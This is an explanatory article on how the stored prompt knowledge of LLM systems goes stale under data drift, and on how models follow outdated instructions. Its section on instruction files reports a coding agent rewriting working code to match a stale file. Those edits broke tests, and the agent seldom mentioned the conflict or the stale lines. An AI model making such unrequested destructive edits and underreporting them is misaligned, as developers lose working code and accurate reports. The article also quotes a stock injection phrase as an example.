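# Outdated Stored Knowledge in Prompted AI Systems: How Data Drift Makes It Wrong and How It Is Revised

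## Stored knowledge in prompted systems, and what drift is

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its output depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and stay fixed afterwards, and on the prompt, the text that arrives with each request. The prompt has so much influence that companies seldom train a model for a particular job. Instead, someone writes down what the job requires, and the software puts that text in front of every request. A prompted system is an AI system of this kind, in which text given to a model with fixed weights sets the behaviour on a task. Its stored knowledge is the text that its operator keeps outside the model and puts into the prompt.

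Stored knowledge goes out of date when prices rise, laws change or customers begin to ask about other things, but the system keeps using the old text. Whoever runs the system then has to find the outdated entries and retire, rewrite or replace them, often without being able to retrain the model.

A company that uses a language model to check travel expenses might store a rule (a hotel bill above €150 a night needs a manager's approval), a few labelled examples (past claims, each with a clerk's decision), a fact (the mileage rate is 30 cents a kilometre) and an instruction (send doubtful claims to the Leeds office). Any of this stored knowledge can become stale, meaning it was correct when written but no longer is. Even the instruction, which was never true or false, becomes stale if the Leeds office closes, because sending claims there is no longer the right thing to do.

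### How the knowledge gets written, and when it becomes fixed

During initialisation, someone writes the first version of the stored knowledge, usually from a sample of early data or an expert's experience. A language model often does part of the writing. *LLM as Detector* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of initialisation for a system that looks for abnormal rows in tables, such as fraudulent online purchases.

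They start with rows that they know to be normal. They compute the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of each numerical column, and the share of rows in each category for each categorical column. An algorithm then estimates which columns depend on which others. Because the whole table would not fit into a prompt, they group similar rows and keep one real row from the middle of each group. They put all of this into a single prompt, and a language model with unaltered weights returns a short program that scores any new row from 0 (normal) to 100 (extremely abnormal). The program contains the statistics from the prompt as constants.

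The knowledge is fixed at that point. In use, the program measures how far a new value x lies from the stored mean μ in units of the stored standard deviation σ, |x − μ| / σ, and larger results bring larger penalties. Values outside the stored range and categories missing from the sample also bring large penalties. New rows do not change the scoring. Suppose that purchases averaged €40 in the sample, with a standard deviation of €10, and that the ordinary purchase has since risen to €70. The program will score an ordinary purchase as three standard deviations from the mean for as long as it runs. Nguyen and colleagues report better detection than 15 other methods across 24 datasets, but they drew the sample rows and the normal test rows at random from the same pool, so their results don't show how well the stored statistics work after the data changes.

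In that system, the model is no longer used once the program exists. More commonly, the stored text goes into the prompt with every request. *Follow the Rules* (2024), a method for spotting unusual events in video, starts from a few randomly chosen normal frames. One model describes each frame in words ("There are four people in the image"), a language model derives rules from each description, and a final call merges the rules into one set, favouring those that recur. The rules depend on which frames were chosen and what the camera was recording at the time, so they are as old as those frames, even if no one recorded the date.

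Some prompted systems continue to edit their stored knowledge after initialisation. They keep a playbook, an itemised list of strategies and rules, and change it in the light of feedback, which is any signal about whether an output was right. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), a framework for language models in Vietnamese education, gives the arrangement in two equations:

Playbookₜ₊₁ = Apply(Playbookₜ, Δₜ)  and  φₜ₊₁ = φₜ

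Here Δₜ is the set of edits drawn from interaction t, and φ stands for the weights. All the adaptation happens in text that a person can read. Under these equations, an entry that no edit changes carries over to the next version, however old it is.

### Knowledge in the weights ages separately

A language model also stores a great deal of knowledge in its weights, and that knowledge ages from the training cutoff, the date when the training data end. The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026. The training data of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* end in June 2026, and the model was released on September 1, so its weights were about two months out of date at release. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) calls the lag after the cutoff a "temporal knowledge gap". Such gaps are hard to detect from the model's own output. According to *Detecting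 Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a model can give an outdated answer with high confidence, so a safeguard that looks things up only when the model is uncertain would not look up the answer.

Stored knowledge starts aging when someone writes it, or when someone collects the sample it is based on, and switching to a newer model does not update it. OpenAI will shut down its GPT-5 model on December 11, 2026, and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. An operator who switches gets newer weights but keeps the same old text unless someone revises it. OpenAI also set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for the reusable prompts it hosted for customers. It advised them to move the content into their own application code, but moving the text does not update it.

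Retrieval slightly blurs the distinction between outdated weights and outdated stored knowledge. It selects stored or external text and adds it to the prompt when a question arrives. Operators often use it to compensate for old weights, but it helps only as far as the retrieved text is current. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) describes assistants whose notes depend on tables in other applications. If someone changes a table and the assistant isn't notified, a similarity search still returns the best-matching notes, even though the information they were based on is out of date. This is a failure of stored knowledge and is unrelated to the model's cutoff.

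### What drift is

An entry goes stale because something outside it changed, and statisticians have an exact way to describe such changes. Let X be an input, such as an expense claim, and let y be the correct answer for it. Pₜ(X, y) is the probability, at time t, of meeting that input together with that answer. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, a review of the field, say that drift occurs when, at some time t,

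Pₜ(X, y) ≠ Pₜ₊₁(X, y).

One strange claim doesn't count as drift, because a single case reveals too little about the overall distribution. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) compares time t with any later time t + δ. This version suits stored knowledge better because operators care about the difference between the day of writing and today, and many steps too small to notice individually can add up to a large one.

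The joint probability can be written as a product in two ways, P(X, y) = P(X) P(y | X) = P(y) P(X | y), and changes in three of these four factors have their own names.

A change in P(X) is a change in the inputs. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days and then used in rain and snow. The new pictures differ from the training data, but the correct answers have not changed, because a car in the snow is still a car.

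Prior probability shift is the statisticians' term for a change in P(y), or how often each answer occurs. It happens, for example, when spam in a mailbox grows from one message in ten to one in two.

When P(y | X) changes, the answer for a given input changes. For example, the same dose of a drug does less for a patient who has developed resistance to it.

One of these changes can cause another. Suppose the word "invoice" appears in 20% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail. If spam makes up 10% of the mailbox, a message containing the word has about a 31% probability of being spam, by Bayes' theorem. If spam grows to half the mailbox, the probability rises to 80%. Spam looks the same as before and each message's correct label is unchanged, but a stored rule that mail about invoices is usually legitimate is now wrong. A change in a hidden cause can have the same effect. In a medical example from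 Barboza and colleagues, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes, even though the treatment works as well as before.

The term "concept drift" is used in two ways. Lu and colleagues use it for any change in the joint distribution. Other writers keep it for a change in P(y | X), also known as real drift, and call a change in the inputs virtual drift or covariate shift. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (Chung, Chaddha and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example of concept drift in which face recognition systems had to identify people wearing masks during the pandemic. On the narrower usage, this is a change in the inputs, because the correct name for a face is the same with or without a mask. The narrower usage is better for stored text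 because it reserves "concept drift" for cases in which the correct answer to the same input has changed, and leaves "drift" as the general term.

Concept drift can also occur without any visible change in the inputs. If the company raises its hotel limit from €150 to €200, tomorrow's claims look just like today's, and only the correct decisions differ. Barboza and colleagues prove that if the answer does not influence any of the observed inputs, a change in how the answer is determined leaves P(X) unchanged. Drift detectors that monitor only the inputs cannot detect such a change.

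Drift also differs in its timing. Abrupt drift happens at a definite moment, as when a new regulation comes into force. In gradual drift the old and new situations coexist for a time. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes it as a period in which samples come from both distributions with different probabilities, which in symbols is

Pₜ = (1 − αₜ) P_old + αₜ P_new,

with αₜ growing from 0 to 1. Customers who switch one by one to a new way of paying produce this pattern, and while it lasts the old rule and its replacement are each right for some of them. The same survey separates this from incremental drift, in which the distribution itself slides smoothly, as when hotel prices creep upwards. There is then no moment at which a new rule plainly takes over.

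In recurring drift, an earlier situation returns. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) gives the example of public transport, which people use differently on working days and at weekends. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, mention winter, when people move less and have higher heart rates. Lu and colleagues observe that the research aim here is to find the best-matching old concept quickly, whereas with the other drift patterns it is to recover accuracy quickly. This gives operators a good reason to archive an outdated entry instead of deleting it.

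### Why operators do not simply retrain

Retraining is the traditional answer to drift, and it can work. *CALM* (Devireddy and Huang, 2025) describes a system that detects anomalies in streams of measurements. A forecasting model predicts the next values and flags readings that fall too far from the forecast. A language model then classifies each flagged reading as a passing blip or part of a lasting shift. The system collects the useful cases, fine-tunes the forecaster on them (trains the existing model further on a smaller set of data) and swaps in the new version. On most datasets in the paper's benchmark, it beat the same forecaster without retraining. This method requires being able to change the forecaster's weights.

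Many operators never hold a language model's weights, because they reach the model through an interface that only accepts and returns text. The page for GPT-6 Astra lists fine-tuning as not supported. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned stop working when OpenAI retires the base models. This is one company's policy, and the software company Tessl points out that teams can still fine-tune openly available models, as well as some Google and Anthropic models through cloud platforms. But an operator whose product runs on OpenAI's newest models can only edit the text it gives the model.

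*A comprehensive survey on integrating large language models with knowledge-based methods* (Yang, Some and colleagues, 2025) lists the computing power needed for training among the main obstacles to using language models in practice. *MemOS* (2025) adds the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys older abilities. Forgetting looks like less of a concern than it used to. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, models trained further on data from after their cutoff kept an average accuracy within 0.01 of the original across thirteen standard tasks. That result does not settle the matter for narrower training, such as when a company tunes a model on a small set of its own expense claims.

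Delay is a stronger reason, especially when drift is abrupt. Retraining needs examples from after the change, and there are none on the morning a new hotel limit takes effect, but a clerk can type the new limit into the prompt the evening before.

The last reason is auditability. An auditor can read the hotel rule and, if the company keeps a history, see who changed it and when. If the same rule is stored across billions of weights, nobody can readily locate it. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists poor traceability among the defects of knowledge held in weights, and *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) counts readability as an advantage of changing the text. However, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that changing a prompt or document collection can alter a product's behaviour with no visible change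 in its code, and that a regulated product may then need assessing again. With a text edit, the operator can show the assessor exactly which words changed. Researchers rarely tested on equal terms whether text edits perform as well as retraining before *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) proposed a common protocol for updates to prompts, memory and weights.

### Notice, locate, change

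Lu and colleagues divide the handling of drift into detection (whether anything has changed), understanding (when, how and where it changed) and adaptation. Ordinary classifiers can often be updated without the understanding step, because retraining doesn't require knowing which part of the classifier was wrong. In Khan and Sadaoui's general procedure, when an error measure crosses a threshold, the classifier is retrained on a window of recent labelled data and the old data are dropped.

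An operator with two hundred stored entries, three of them stale, would be foolish to discard them all, because 197 are still good. The operator therefore has to detect that something has changed, find the entries that the change has made stale, and revise those. A prompted system needs more than a classifier does at the second step. The month's totals will show a jump in disputed expense claims, but they will not show whether the problem is the hotel limit, the mileage rate or an example that a clerk pasted in two years ago.

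## How drift makes a stored rule wrong or biased

In a website's first week, the operations team writes a rule that flags any request slower than 200 milliseconds. Healthy requests that week take 120 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 25 ms, and their times follow a normal distribution. The cutoff is (200 − 120) / 25 = 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so the rule flags only about 0.07% of healthy requests. With a million healthy requests a day, the team gets about 700 false alarms daily.

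Later the company adds a security check to every request, and the average for healthy requests rises to 180 ms with the same spread. The cutoff is now only (200 − 180) / 25 = 0.8 standard deviations above the average, so about 21% of healthy requests exceed it and the team gets about 212,000 false alarms a day. A 50% rise in the average increased false alarms about three-hundredfold because the tail of a normal distribution falls off very quickly.

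Drift causes other problems besides false alarms. Suppose one request in a thousand is faulty and a fault adds 100 ms. The table compares the first week with two later situations, one where the site has slowed down and one where an upgrade has made it faster.

| Average healthy request | Share of healthy requests above 200 ms | Share of faulty requests above 200 ms | Share of alerts that are real |
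|---|---|---|---|
| 120 ms (first week) | 0.07% | 79% | 53% |
| 180 ms (slower site) | 21% | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| 80 ms (faster site) | under 0.0001% | 21% | over 99% |

On the slower site the rule catches nearly every fault, but only about one alert in 200 is real. On the faster site almost every alert is real, but the rule misses four faults in five. A team that tracks only one of these rates could easily conclude the rule has improved. The faster site is probably more dangerous, because frequent false alarms at least prompt someone to investigate.

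### When only one group drifts

Now suppose that the slowdown affects a single region with 10% of the traffic. The overall false alarm rate is

0.9 × 0.07% + 0.1 × 21% ≈ 2.2%.

The false alarm rate is still 0.07% in most places but 21% in the drifted region, so no user's requests have a rate of 2.2%. If a flag means an extra identity check, people in that region face the check about 300 times as often as everyone else. The rule has become biased, in the sense that its errors fall mainly on one group, even though it applies the same cutoff to everybody.

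A team that looks only at the overall false-alarm rate may also fix the rule the wrong way. To bring that rate back to 0.07% with a single cutoff, the team would have to raise the cutoff to about 242 ms. In the regions that never drifted, faulty requests average 220 ms, so the rule would catch about 19% of them instead of 79%. A separate cutoff of 260 ms for the drifted region would restore the original rates everywhere, but the team can choose it only after finding out which region the false alarms come from.

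Drift is harder to detect when it affects a smaller group. In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) generated artificial loan applications and changed the correct decisions for one randomly chosen subgroup. When the subgroup made up 2% of the data, a classifier's accuracy within it fell to zero, while overall accuracy fell by about 2%. Four standard drift detectors worked almost perfectly when the subgroup made up roughly a tenth or more of the data, but poorly when it was smaller.

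*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2024) gives a related example, using a dataset for predicting people's income bracket. In this hypothetical case, pay rises for women under 36 in the private sector, who make up about 10% of the people in the data. Although the model's overall accuracy barely changes, it now gets many of these women wrong after classifying them almost perfectly before, so the outdated model harms the people whose circumstances have improved.

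### Old thresholds, reversed relations and missing categories

An obsolete threshold is the easiest of these failures to repair. Ships broadcast their identity by radio, but nothing in the message proves who sent it. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that recognises transmitters by small quirks of their hardware. Its alarm threshold was meant to give 5% false alarms on genuine traffic, but at least ten days later it gave 20.9%. The detector still ranked unknown transmitters above known ones nearly as well as before, so the main problem was the threshold. Resetting it on less than five hours of fresh traffic brought false alarms down to 5.3%.

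Age in days would not have shown reliably how far off that threshold was. By the same study's measure, genuine signals recorded half an hour or more after enrolment already showed about four fifths of the ten-day shift.

Changing a rule's threshold does not help when the relation between a measurement and what it indicates reverses. *ARGOS* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a training job on 256 graphics processors (GPUs) that stalled because of a network fault. High GPU use normally means that a job is making progress, but these GPUs were at full use because they were waiting for one another. The engineers' hand-written rules missed the fault, and someone stopped the job half an hour later. A rule that treats high use as healthy is wrong here at any cutoff, so the engineers had to add an opposite rule that flags GPUs that stay at 100% for more than 15 minutes. The hang is a special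 case rather than a lasting drift, but if such hangs became common, the old rule would be wrong most of the time.

Some inputs belong to a category that did not exist when the rule was written. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated attacks on a large technology company's computers and tuned the detection system without some types of attack. The complete system found 61% of attacks in the main tests, but only 17% of attacks of the excluded types. A rule still gives an answer for an unfamiliar category, based on a default that its author may have chosen without much thought. The table-checking program of Nguyen and colleagues gives unfamiliar categories a large penalty, so if a shop starts accepting a new payment method, the program treats every purchase made with it as suspicious.

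An unrepresentative first sample can make a stored rule wrong from the first day. Canale also trained a neural network to recognise malware from a file's raw bytes, then tested it on harmless programs built with tools absent from the training data. The network flagged 29.9% of them for further inspection, against 0.09% of harmless files built with familiar tools. A classifier that used structural features of the files still separated malware from these programs almost perfectly. The share of harmless files that come from unfamiliar tools will vary between companies, so 29.9% is not a rate to expect in practice.

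Small samples make such gaps likely. A random sample of 100 cases has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing a kind of case that makes up 1% of traffic. A rule with such a gap was wrong for the missing cases from the start, so it isn't strictly stale. To an operator it can look like drift, because the errors begin when the missing cases start to arrive. Going back to an earlier version of the rule won't fix the errors if no version was right for those cases.

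### Rules that block the evidence against them

Suppose the latency rule, which so far has only raised alarms, now makes the server cut off any request that reaches 200 ms. Once the average has drifted to 180 ms, the server cuts off 21% of healthy requests, and nobody learns that they would have succeeded. The completed requests in the log average about 171 ms, with a standard deviation of about 19 ms. An engineer who repeats the original calculation on this log (the average plus 3.2 standard deviations) gets a cutoff of 231 ms instead of the correct 260 ms. At 231 ms, the server still rejects about 2% of healthy requests, roughly thirty times the intended rate.

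Selective feedback of this kind arises wherever a decision determines which outcomes people see. Researchers call it the selective labels problem, which *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) defines as the lack of observed outcomes under one of the possible decisions. A bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. Police find crimes in the areas they patrol, and using those findings to plan the next patrols can reinforce earlier errors.

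Retraining on the visible outcomes can make matters much worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example, described here as a lending decision. Every applicant would repay. A single feature x equals −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the other 10%. The bank's model has one adjustable number θ, between 0 and a maximum B. It estimates the chance of repayment as 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)), and the bank lends when θx is at least 0.

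If the bank had everyone's outcomes, the best permitted value would be θ = 0, and it would lend to all applicants. But if the bank starts with any positive θ, it lends only to the 10% with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining on their records pushes θ up to the maximum. If B is 5, the model now gives the other 90% a 0.7% chance of repaying, though all of them would have repaid. The example is extreme because it was built for a proof. It also contains no drift, since the applicants never change and retraining alone makes the model worse.

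*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) gives the general mechanism in one line:

p_train(i) ∝ p_cand(i) · e(i).

Here p_cand(i) is how often cases of type i arrive, e(i) is the probability that the system lets such a case through, and p_train(i) is how often such cases appear in the data the system learns from. If e(i) is zero, cases of that type never appear in the data, so later data cannot correct the score that led to their rejection. One remedy is to keep e(i) above some minimum by letting through a small random share of the cases the system would otherwise reject. This costs money when the rejections would have been right, and in some settings, such as fraud or medicine, it may be unacceptable.

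Valdrighi and colleagues avoid such experiments. For each rejected applicant, they assume a range for the chance of repayment and train against the worst case within it. In a simulated lending market, this performed nearly as well as retraining with every outcome known. However, the method needs a believable range, and a range of 0 to 1 gives it very little information.

A rule that only raises alarms makes the opposite kind of error, a missed fault, hard to detect. Engineers investigate alerts, so they discover the false ones. They seldom investigate requests that the rule passed, so they learn of a missed fault only if something else reveals it. On the faster website in the table, the team would have almost no labelled examples of the faults the rule missed.

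### Argos and CodeAD: rules written from early data

Several recent systems use a language model to write detection rules from an early batch of labelled data. The rules are code that runs without the model, as Nguyen and colleagues' program does.

Argos, which Gu and colleagues developed at Microsoft, looks for anomalies in measurements from cloud computers, such as processor use and network traffic. It takes past measurements with labeled anomalies, cut into chunks of 500 to 2,500 points. One model call proposes rules as a Python function with comments. Another runs the function on dummy data and fixes any errors. A third compares the function's accuracy on held-out data with the previous version's. If the new version is less accurate, this call revises it using examples that only the previous version got right. In its faster mode, Argos tries five candidates per round and keeps the best.

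All this checking is necessary because rules that a model wrote without it averaged an F1 score of 0.129 on one of the datasets (F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of anomalies found, and 1 is perfect).

Argos then combines its rules with an existing detector. It writes one set of rules from the anomalies that the detector missed and another from the detector's false alarms. The first set can only turn "normal" into "abnormal", and the second can only do the reverse. The complete system scored 0.897 on data from five internet companies, 0.810 on a Yahoo dataset and 0.929 on data from a Microsoft platform for training AI. The best competing methods scored 0.819, 0.773 and 0.724 respectively. These are the best of five runs for each metric, so a single run of Argos should score somewhat lower.

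Gu and colleagues write that detectors need frequent updates as workloads shift, and their system, Argos, lets engineers update the rules after incidents. But they split most of the data only once, 70% for training and 30% for testing, and did not measure how accuracy changed as the rules aged or whether Argos could repair them after a shift.

The published rules suggest that drift would affect some much more than others. One flags any jump of more than 4,000 between neighbouring measurements, and any run of ten measurements below 2,000 or above 15,000. If the ordinary level rose past 15,000, this rule would flag everything. Another rule, from an early trial, flags values more than three standard deviations from the average of the chunk being checked. On the website that slowed to 180 ms, a rule of this form would raise its cutoff to about 255 ms. It would do the same if the slowdown were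 itself a fault, so a relative rule avoids false alarms after a harmless change but can miss a real fault.

*CodeAD* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules that detect abnormal logs, the lines of text that software records as it runs. It takes labelled windows of 20 lines and groups those that share frequent words. From the largest group, it picks a varied window and the windows most similar to it, and shows the model five normal and five abnormal ones. The model describes in words what separates the normal windows from the abnormal ones, and then writes the rule as a Python function. CodeAD runs the function on these ten windows and has the model repair any mistakes. It then tests the function on the remaining training windows of the same kind, to catch rules that depend on an accidental detail such as one machine's address. It discards any rule that misclassifies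 even one window of the opposite kind in a separate validation set. The process then repeats on the windows that no rule covers yet.

When OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote the rules, CodeAD achieved F1 scores of 92.6%, 97.3% and 87.0% on three public datasets, on average 3.6 points above the best competitor. Nearly all of its alarms were real, but it found only 77.5% of the anomalies in Thunderbird, the dataset with the lowest score.

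New kinds of failure are a particular risk for CodeAD. It applies its rules for normal windows first, then those for abnormal ones. It labels a window that matches neither as normal to limit false alarms, so a failure unlike any in the training data will usually not raise an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues chose the opposite default. Huang and colleagues themselves list alerts for never-before-seen log messages among the rules that engineers commonly use. They suggest that engineers investigating an incident look at unmatched windows first, but this helps only once someone knows there is an incident.

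Huang and colleagues say that engineers can review, customise or retire the rules as systems evolve, but they did not test the rules over time either. Thunderbird contains more than 200 million log messages, and they used only the earliest 10 million, following earlier studies. They could have run the finished rules on the later messages to measure how quickly the rules become outdated.

Amazon did run a short test of this kind. *LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning* (Zhang and Jain, 2026) describes rules that the company uses to spot stock problems across hundreds of millions of products. Language models label past data under experts' guidance, and a model then writes and improves the rules. Many of the rules contain fixed numbers. For example, one flags any product whose weekly stock measure reaches 80. On 10,000 products, the rules reached an F1 of 92% against labels produced by the same process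 as the training labels.

Zhang and Jain then compared the rules with two conventional classifiers over five successive weekly windows. One week included a holiday, when demand jumped and anomalies became much more common. The classifiers got worse and the rules held up, which Zhang and Jain attribute to the rules' deterministic and consistent logic. Consistency can't fully explain the result, because an outdated rule is consistent too. A fixed cutoff suits this kind of drift because the holiday made problems more frequent without changing what counted as a problem. If Amazon changed how it calculates the stock measure so that 80 became an ordinary value, the same rule would flag healthy products every week.

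## Why models follow outdated text in their prompts

The rules in the previous section ran as code, which does the same thing whatever has changed around it. A language model that reads the stored knowledge with each request can use a newer entry in place of an outdated one. In experiments, however, models often follow the outdated entry even when the prompt contains both. For example, the expense checker might apply the old hotel limit of €150 even though its prompt also contains a newer entry with €200.

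### Stale entries still match the question

When the stored entries do not all fit into a prompt, the system retrieves only some of them. Typically, software turns the question and every entry into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the entries closest to the question, as measured by cosine similarity. This comparison does not account for whether an entry is still true, so a question about the hotel limit matches "the limit is €150" about as well as "the limit is €200".

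In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) measured how often a search ranks an outdated version of a fact above the current one. The test set has 468 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and the store contains every version. A cosine search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions about the current value. Re-sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first for 92.5% of questions.

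But the outdated versions stay in the prompt, a line or two further down. To test whether this matters, Murshed compared two stores that returned the same top statement for all 468 questions. One store had overwritten the old versions, while the other had kept them, so they filled some of the lower places in its results. Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available model from Alibaba, answered 98.3% of questions correctly using the store without old versions and 32.7% using the store that kept them.

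The prompts showed no dates, so nobody could tell from the two statements which team is current. This makes the result less damning than it looks. The model did worse than a coin toss, probably because it took the statement lower in the list to be the later one. When Murshed reversed the order of the statements in a related test, re-sorting by date raised the model's accuracy instead of lowering it. When the prompt showed the year of each statement, the model scored 98.3% with either store.

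### An obsolete fact beside its replacement

A model may follow outdated text even when the prompt shows which text is newer. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of numbered statements in which a higher-numbered statement replaces any lower-numbered one it conflicts with. An early statement gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one gives Thomas Kyd, so the correct answer is Kyd. The history contains 455 statements, and 74 of the 100 questions concern a fact with an older, conflicting version.

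The first experiment varied the evidence budget, the maximum amount of retrieved text in the prompt. With 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for about four statements, Qwen2.5-7B answered 45% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 40% at 128 tokens, 36% at 256 and 32% at 512, which is enough for about 34 statements. The newest statement was in the prompt for every question at every budget, so the wrong answers were not due to the search missing it.

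The obsolete statements were already in the prompt at 64 tokens, so the larger budgets did not introduce them. At 64 tokens, the model correctly answered all 26 questions without a conflict but only 19 of the 74 with one. At 512 tokens, it correctly answered 23 of the first group and 9 of the second. The additional text seems to have made an already difficult choice harder. However, the sweep compares different questions, so the 74 might be harder for reasons other than the conflict.

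A second experiment removes that doubt. For each of the 74 questions, Poikarayil and colleagues built two prompts of four statements. One contained the newest statement and three unrelated statements that shared no content words with the question. In the other, the obsolete statement replaced one of the unrelated statements. The question, the newest statement and the instructions, which explained that higher numbers replace lower ones, stayed the same. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from the swap.

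The swap reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 100% to 44.6%. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B, which is newer and larger, fell from 100% to 87.8%. The two models made 50 errors in total after the swap, and in every case the model gave the obsolete value.

Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the benchmark. The obsolete values often match the real world (Beaumarchais did write *The Marriage of Figaro*), so the model's weights favour them too. The weights can't be the whole cause, because both models answered every question correctly when the obsolete statement was absent, but they may make a model more likely to follow that statement. Stored facts about public matters have the same problem, since a model trained before the change also learned the old value, but private facts such as a company's hotel limit do not.

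In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave a variable a new value and then asked for the latest one. World knowledge has much less to do with the resulting errors. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were old values of the right variable. The model was nearly perfect on prompts of the same length without reassignments.

Guo and colleagues also looked inside the model, using dialogues in which a user changes preferences. When it answered with an old value, a simple classifier reading its internal state still gave the current value an average probability of 85%. The model had not lost the information. The failure seems to lie in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next word. Each position gets a score, and its share of the attention is proportional to e raised to that score. If the current value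 scores one point more than each of k old values, its share among them is

e / (e + k).

The figure falls from 73% with one old value to 25% with eight. The current value outweighs any single old value but not all of them combined. In a causal test, the researchers replaced the part of the computation that draws attention to the old values with its counterpart from a successful run. This recovered about half of the gap in scores between the right and wrong answers. Each outdated version an operator leaves in a playbook could therefore make the next error more likely.

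Labelling an old value as historical may not stop a model from giving it as the answer either. When Guo and colleagues moved a mention explicitly marked as historical closer to the question, the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B answered with the old value rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. OpenAI's GPT-4o made no such errors in either version.

### Instruction files that no longer match the code

Stored instructions influence models more strongly than other stored text, because developers train models to obey instructions. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which are language models that can use tools to read, edit and run software. Software teams give these agents an instruction file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent receives at the start of every session. Teams often forget to update this file when they change their code.

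For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the code disagree. In one, the file's instruction is to report progress with the print command, but every existing module uses a logging library. The conflicts cover 16 kinds of convention, and each kind appears in both directions, so a model's own preference for logging would not favour the file or the code overall. The agent had to add a feature that required four or five such choices, and the request did not mention conventions.

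Two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol, followed the stale file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the existing code in 4.2%. Claude Code named the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs but generally still followed the file, treating the code as the part that didn't conform.

Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote the existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

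*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) reports the same preference. In 39 trials, agents followed a written standard over contradicting code at every contested decision. They did so even when the standard required the worse practice, such as calculating money with imprecise floating-point numbers, so a preference for better code cannot explain their choices.

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the two sources reach the model. Claude Code places the file in a user message, under a preamble stating that these instructions override the model's defaults. The code arrives only as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" cannot take over an agent. The same ranking places an outdated line about print above the code.

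The explanation is plausible, but Xu and Wu did not test it directly. One direct test would be to put the same stale line into a tool's output and see whether agents stop following it.

### When a command fails and when nothing does

An agent gets no warning that a convention is stale, because the code it produces still runs. A stale file path should be easier to notice, because it causes an error as soon as the agent uses it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three real lines with stale paths from active open-source projects. One gives a command for running tests in a folder that has since moved, one names the file that holds a piece of code, and one describes where to put a new component. Across 732 runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 bugs with each line left stale, corrected or removed.

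| Stale line | Runs that used the old path | Bugs fixed with the stale line |
|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Procedure for a new component | 55 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Location of code | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 |

The agents used a stale line when the task led them to it. Every fix ends with running the tests, so almost every run encountered the test command, but no task needed the file in the third case. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 found the current one, typically within two more tool calls. With the stale test command, Sonnet needed about a third more calls per task (7.8 instead of 5.8). For Haiku, whose runs varied widely, the study could not detect a difference.

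Even here the error was easy to miss. The test program found no tests and reported a failure, but the agents had passed its output through a second command to shorten it, and the shell reported only that the second command had succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the fix ran no tests.

The agents also mentioned the outdated line in their final reply in only 21 of the 133 runs and never edited an instruction file, so the problem remained for the next session. Correcting the line stopped all use of the old path. Deleting it was less effective. Agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs on the procedure, and Sonnet again needed 7.8 calls on the test command because it had to work out how to run the tests.

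In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed the error message. Their agents completed one task with a calendar, a task list or a mail service, and then got a second task of the same kind after the service had silently changed. In one case, the name of the field for a meeting's participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The service still accepted the old name but ignored it, so it stored the meeting without participants.

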